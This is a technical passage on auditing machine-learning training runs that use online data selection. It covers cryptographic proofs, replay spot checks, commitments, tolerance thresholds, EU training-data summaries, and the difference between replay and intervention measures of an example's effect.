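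Verifying a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but proving one training step of a small image classifier on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested only image classifiers and a film recommender. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for fine-tuning a language model with LoRA on texts of 2,048 tokens.

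To extend ZkAudit to online selection, the developer could use the public random numbers to set the order of the candidates instead of the order of the training examples. Each proof would then have to cover the scoring as well as the update. The developer could avoid proving a sort by proving that $b$ candidates score at or above a threshold and all the others score at or below it. The forward passes for scoring would add much more work than this check, so the proofs would probably take several times as long.

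Such proofs use exact integer arithmetic, so rounding could not cause disputes about candidates near the cutoff. However, no one seems to have tested one for a selection rule that depends on the learner's loss.

### ReplayAudit

In fine-tuning, the auditor is often a client who has paid a provider to train a model. Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for this case. During training, the provider records a hash of every step and saves the full training state at regular intervals. After the last step, the provider seals the records by sending the auditor a hash that covers all of them. The auditor waits for this hash before choosing at random which steps to check. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays the run up to that step and compares the result with the sealed record.

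The chance of choosing at least one false step depends on the number of steps $N$, the number of false steps $k$ and the number of checks $s$:

$$P = 1-\binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

The fraction is the probability that none of the $s$ checks falls on a deviating step. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, chosen uniformly at random, the calculated probability of finding at least one deviation is 5% when the run contains one, 23% when it contains five, and 41% when it contains ten. Finding a single deviation with 90% probability would take 180 checks, almost the whole run.

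In longer runs, the chance of detecting false steps depends more on their share than on their number. If 1% of the steps are false, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the run has 20,000 steps or 122,000, as in the JEST run on 4 billion examples. If only one of the 122,000 steps is false, the same 300 checks have a 0.25% chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore show that a run mostly followed its rule, but they are very unlikely to find a single altered batch.

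Each check also requires replaying the steps since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, 300 separate checks replay about 15,000 steps, or 12% of the 122,000-step run. Checking every replayed step makes better use of this work. If the false steps are scattered at random, checking three complete intervals of 100 steps gives a 95% chance of finding one. If they are concentrated in a few intervals, the auditor has to check many more intervals.

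Xia and colleagues also tried using the provider's own reports to choose which steps to check. Their program ranks steps by changes in the loss and the size of the update, and takes 80% of the checks from the most unusual 15% of steps. When they quadrupled the learning rate at 5 of 200 steps, their method needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one of those steps, while uniform sampling needed 74. When they skipped the update at five steps instead, their method needed 92 checks in two of three runs. The provider controls these reports, so they can help an auditor decide where to look but cannot show that a step was correct.

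In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the provider falsely reported an update of size zero at step 35. The auditor had randomly chosen this step to check and obtained a size of 0.085, so the run failed the audit. The audit stopped at this first failure but still took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the 100 training steps. The method also requires matching hardware and software, and its deterministic settings and recording made training 13% to 50% slower at this model size.

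However, ReplayAudit takes each batch as given, so a provider who picked every batch by hand and recorded it honestly would pass the audit.

### Commitments for online selection

The developer cannot commit to the training batches in advance, but can commit to everything that determines them. If the candidate order, the selection rule, the reference model and the starting state are fixed, the batches follow from the two equations for selection and update. The developer would publish hashes of the following:

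| Item | When to commit | What the developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings of the selection rule | Before training | Describe a different rule afterwards that fits the log |
| Candidate data and their order | Before training | Remove unwanted examples before scoring |
| Reference model and stored losses | Before training | Change the losses to favour chosen examples |
| Initial parameters and source of random numbers | Before training | Try many starting points or draws and keep the preferred one |
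| Scores, selected examples and training states | During training | Invent a history for the finished model |

The developer should publish the hashes of the data, the rule and the reference model before a public source generates the seed. Otherwise, the developer would know the seed and could try several reference models until one happened to select the desired data.

The reference model gives the developer the most freedom, because its training data influence which examples are selected. A run can therefore follow the selection rule at every step and still favour a source that the developer chose. A hash only proves that the developer used the declared model throughout, so the auditor must also check that model's training data and how it was trained.

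The inputs to some selection rules change during training. BLADE regularly replaces its reference model, so the developer can commit in advance only to the procedure and the validation data, and must record each new reference model. In reinforcement learning, the developer can commit in advance only to the prompts, because the learner generates the answers during the run.

### Checking a selection step

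To check a selection step, the auditor restores the learner's state and scores the candidates again. For RHO-LOSS at a filtering ratio of 0.9, the check takes 4.3 times as much compute as replaying the update alone. The auditor also needs the rejected candidates, so the developer has to disclose ten times as many examples for each step as the update used.

In RHO-LOSS, the auditor could detect large violations with much less work. Replaying the update already computes the learner's loss on all 32 selected examples, at least in networks without batch normalisation. Suppose three of them rank near the middle of the 320 candidates. If the logged cutoff is correct, the three fall clearly below it. If the logged cutoff is low enough to include them, almost half of the 288 rejected candidates score above it, and rescoring five of the 288 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these.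 The auditor would also have to recompute some of the stored reference losses, because false ones could make almost any selection look correct.

This shortcut works less well for JEST, where a pair's score depends on the pairs already in the batch. It also misses small violations, such as replacing an example just above the cutoff with one just below it.

Rounding can cause the same kind of mismatch even when the developer is honest, so the auditor needs a tolerance, ideally based on how much scores differ between the developer's hardware and the auditor's in a test run. Any mismatch outside the tolerance counts as a violation. The auditor then continues from the logged batch, as a developer would when testing the log.

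The tolerance should be as small as possible, because a dishonest developer can use undecidable candidates to favour certain data. With 320 normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, a tolerance of 0.004 leaves about one undecidable candidate every two steps. A tolerance of 0.05 leaves between five and six per step, a large share of a batch of 32.

An auditor can look for such favouritism by counting the disputed choices from each source. Suppose the log and the auditor's scores disagree about 400 texts from one publisher. If rounding caused the disagreements, the log should include about 200 of those texts, give or take 20. If it includes 250, the developer has to explain why.

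If the selection rule uses random draws, the auditor can also compare the logged probabilities with the outcomes. Out of 10,000 candidates with a selection probability of 0.3, about 3,000 should be in the training batches, give or take 90. This test can reveal whether the developer repeated draws until the result was favourable, but it doesn't show that the probabilities came from the declared rule.

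Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with exactly reproducible arithmetic, which removes the need for a tolerance. They also released their full dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so outsiders can check any step on ordinary computers. But because this arithmetic is slower and their resources were limited, they trained on roughly a tenth of the 4 trillion tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and their model does worse on benchmarks. Their run did not use online selection.

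### What a list of training data leaves out

A list of the data available to a run does not show what the model learnt from. At a filtering ratio of 0.9, a source that provides 5% of the candidates could make up anywhere from 0% to 50% of the examples the model trains on.

All providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a template for these summaries, which is meant as a "common minimal baseline". With online selection, "content used to train" could mean everything the program scored or only the examples that were used in a gradient step.

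An image in JEST's curated set can affect the learner through the reference model, even if it never enters one of the learner's training batches. A copyright holder who wants to know whether a work was used may therefore need to find out whether the program scored it, whether the learner trained on it, and whether the reference model did.

A developer could publish the share of the candidates, the training batches and the reference model's data that came from each source. These shares reveal little about individual examples. The developer could also use a system like ZkAudit to prove that the shares are correct without releasing the data. Akgül and colleagues' proofs already include counters that enforce limits on how much training data comes from each source.

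### Two ways to measure an example's effect

A complete and accurate log does not show how much an example contributed to the finished model. The measured contribution depends on whether the auditor uses replay or an intervention, the two procedures that Rege distinguishes.

Let $z$ be the data up to and including step $t$, and $z'$ the data after it. The auditor multiplies the update at step $t$ by $1+\epsilon$, so $\epsilon=-1$ removes it. Let $\theta^{\epsilon}(z,z')$ be the final parameters and $F$ a measure of the final model, such as its accuracy. The replay effect keeps the later data fixed:

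$$\Delta_{replay}=F(\theta^{\epsilon}(z,z'))-F(\theta^{0}(z,z'))$$

The intervention effect lets the altered learner influence the later data:

$$\Delta_{int}=\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim Q^{\epsilon}}\bigl[F(\theta^{\epsilon}(z,z'))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim Q^{0}}\bigl[F(\theta^{0}(z,z'))\bigr]$$

$Q^{\epsilon}$ is the probability distribution of the later data after the change, and $Q^{0}$ is the distribution without it. In a shuffled run, the two are the same, so the intervention effect is the average replay effect.

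Removing an example's update also differs from removing the example from the dataset, because the example still takes up a batch slot that another candidate would otherwise fill. An auditor therefore has to specify what to remove, how the later data change as a result and which property of the final model to measure.

### Why replay is not enough

Rege's proof that replay generally can't determine the intervention effect uses a family of two-step cases. After the first step, the learner's state is 0 in the original run and −1 if the auditor removes the first update. The second step then produces a 1 with probability

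$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}}$$

and a 0 otherwise. Here $\theta$ is the learner's state, and $\gamma$ describes how strongly the data respond to it. The final result is just the number from the second step.

In the original run, the probability of a 1 is 50% whatever $\gamma$ is. A replay with the value fixed at 0 or 1 always ends in that value. The original data and every replay therefore look the same for all values of $\gamma$. But without the first update, the probability of a 1 is 12% if $\gamma=2$ and 88% if $\gamma=-2$.

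In online selection, the selection rule plays the role of $\gamma$. An auditor who can recompute the selections can measure the effect directly, but one who has only the selected batches can't tell how they would have changed.

In Rege's case with opposite signs, a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and becomes more likely to repeat a choice that earned a reward. The learner divides each reward by the probability of the option it chose, so an unlikely choice causes a larger update.

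In a simplified version, both options always pay a reward of 1. The learner starts with a 25% probability of choosing option A. It chooses A in the first round, which raises the probability to 50%. The table shows what happens after a second round with a learning rate of 1.5:

| Procedure | Probability of A in round 2 | Final probability of A after choosing A | Final probability of A after choosing B | Average |
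|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 50% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| Replay without the first update | 50%, as in the original | 99.3% | 4.3% | 51.8% |
| Intervention without the first update | 25% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

Averaged over the two possible second choices, the replay results suggest that the first update slightly lowered the final probability of A. The intervention shows that the update raised it by about 22 percentage points. Replay does not capture the update's main effect, which was to make a second choice of A more likely.

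### A selection run with three steps

The same reversal can happen in online selection. Suppose a clothing classifier trains on one photo per step, always the candidate with the higher reducible loss. At step 1, it trains on a raincoat seen from behind. The table shows the scores of the later candidates with and without that first update:

| Step | Candidate | Score in the original run | Score without the first update |
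|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Raincoat seen from the front | 0.6 | **0.9** |
| 2 | Boots | **0.7** | 0.7 |
| 3 | Parka | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| 3 | Sandals | 0.3 | **0.6** |

The bold scores mark the selected photos. In the original run, the learner has already learned part of what the second raincoat shows by training on the first, so the program chooses the boots instead. After training on the boots, the learner does better on sandals, and the program chooses the parka.

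Assume that the test loss starts at 3.0 and that the photos lower it by fixed amounts: 0.2 for the raincoat from behind, 0.5 for the raincoat from the front, 0.1 each for the boots and the parka, and 0.3 for the sandals. The three procedures then give these results:

| Procedure | Photos used | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Raincoat from behind, boots, parka | 2.6 |
| Replay without the first update | Boots, parka | 2.8 |
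| Recomputation without the first update | Raincoat from the front, sandals | 2.2 |

According to replay, the first photo lowered the test loss by 0.2. According to recomputation, it raised the loss by 0.4, because it led the program to skip two photos that were more useful.

Replay is the better way to measure what one update added to the model, given the data that followed. Recomputation is better for finding out whether the developer would have had a worse model without that update, so it is probably the right method in a dispute about the commercial value of a photo.

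### Random selection with logged probabilities

Rege also identifies a case in which the original data are enough to estimate the intervention's effect. The learner must influence later data only through its choices, the probabilities of those choices must be known, and any later data the altered learner might choose must also have been possible in the original run. His proof covers agents that choose actions, so applying it to batch selection is an inference. The conditions seem to hold if candidates arrive in a fixed order and the program selects among them at random with logged probabilities.

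An auditor can then reweight the original runs by how likely the altered learner was to make the same choices. Let $\pi^0_s$ be the logged probability of the choice at step $s$, and $\pi^{\epsilon}_s$ the altered learner's probability of the same choice. The weight of a run with $T$ steps is

$$\Lambda=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi^{\epsilon}_s}{\pi^{0}_s}$$

Suppose the program in the clothing example chooses photos at step 2 with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. The probability of the boots is 52% in the original run and 45% without the first update. Runs that chose the boots get a weight of 0.86, and runs that chose the raincoat from the front get a weight of 1.16. (Step 3 adds a second factor.)

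With a fixed cutoff, the original program always chooses the boots, so an auditor who repeats the run can't see what happens after it chooses the other raincoat. Random selection gives the auditor more evidence, but three difficulties limit this advantage.

One run gives only one possible outcome, so estimating the average requires many runs from the same starting point. The auditor also has to train the altered learner on the logged batches and rescore the candidates to find that learner's probabilities. With that much access and compute, recomputing the run would usually be simpler.

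The third difficulty is the length of the run, because the weight is a product over all later steps. Suppose the ratio at each step typically differs from 1 by 1%, and the differences are independent. After 1,000 steps, 100 runs are still about as informative as 90 equally weighted ones. After 122,000 steps, a few runs have almost all the weight, and the auditor would need about 200,000 runs to learn as much as from a single run of the altered learner. JEST makes tens of thousands of draws per step, so its weights could become useless within a few hundred steps.

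A small learning rate does not solve this problem by itself. In Rege's two-option setting, the gap between the replay and intervention effects is at most proportional to

$$(T-t)\,\eta_t\sum_{u=t+1}^{T}\eta_u$$

With a constant learning rate $\eta$, this equals $\bigl(\eta\,(T-t)\bigr)^2$. Halving the learning rate reduces the limit to a quarter, and doubling the number of remaining steps quadruples it. The actual gap may be much smaller than this upper limit.

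A compromise is to let the altered learner choose its data for only the next $L$ steps. After that, an unaltered copy of the learner, trained on the same batches, chooses the data for both. $L=0$ gives the average replay effect, and $L$ equal to the number of remaining steps gives the full intervention effect. If each step shrinks the difference between the two learners by 1%, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps, so a small $L$ is enough. Early in training, however, small differences can grow into different final models, and a small $L$ may miss most of the effect.

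Logged probabilities are more useful for measuring short-term effects within a single run. Suppose 1,000 photos each had a selection probability of 0.3, and the program selected 300 of them. At the next checkpoint, the average loss is 0.8 on the selected photos and 1.1 on the others. Selection was random, so the difference of 0.3 estimates how much training on a photo lowers the loss on that photo. If the probabilities differ, the auditor weights each selected photo by $1/\pi$ and each rejected one by $1/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the photo's selection probability. The auditor needs the logged probabilities, the photos and one checkpoint, but doesn't have to retrain the model.

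The estimate is probably somewhat too low, since training on the selected photos also helps with similar photos among the rejected ones. It also doesn't show how a photo affected the rest of the model. But the work doesn't grow with the length of the run, and an auditor can repeat the comparison at every checkpoint. With a fixed cutoff, every selected photo scored higher than every rejected one in its candidate batch, so a fair comparison is possible only near the cutoff.

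Drawing examples at random isn't enough if the probabilities are almost 0 or 1. JEST's factor of 100, for example, makes many of its choices nearly certain. Training on a control stream helps a little. If uniform draws from the candidates fill 5% of each training batch, every candidate has at least a 0.5% chance of selection at a filtering ratio of 0.9. An example selected with a probability of 0.5% gets a weight of 200, so the estimates would still be noisy. A smaller factor would produce more intermediate probabilities but also let more low-scoring examples into the training batches.
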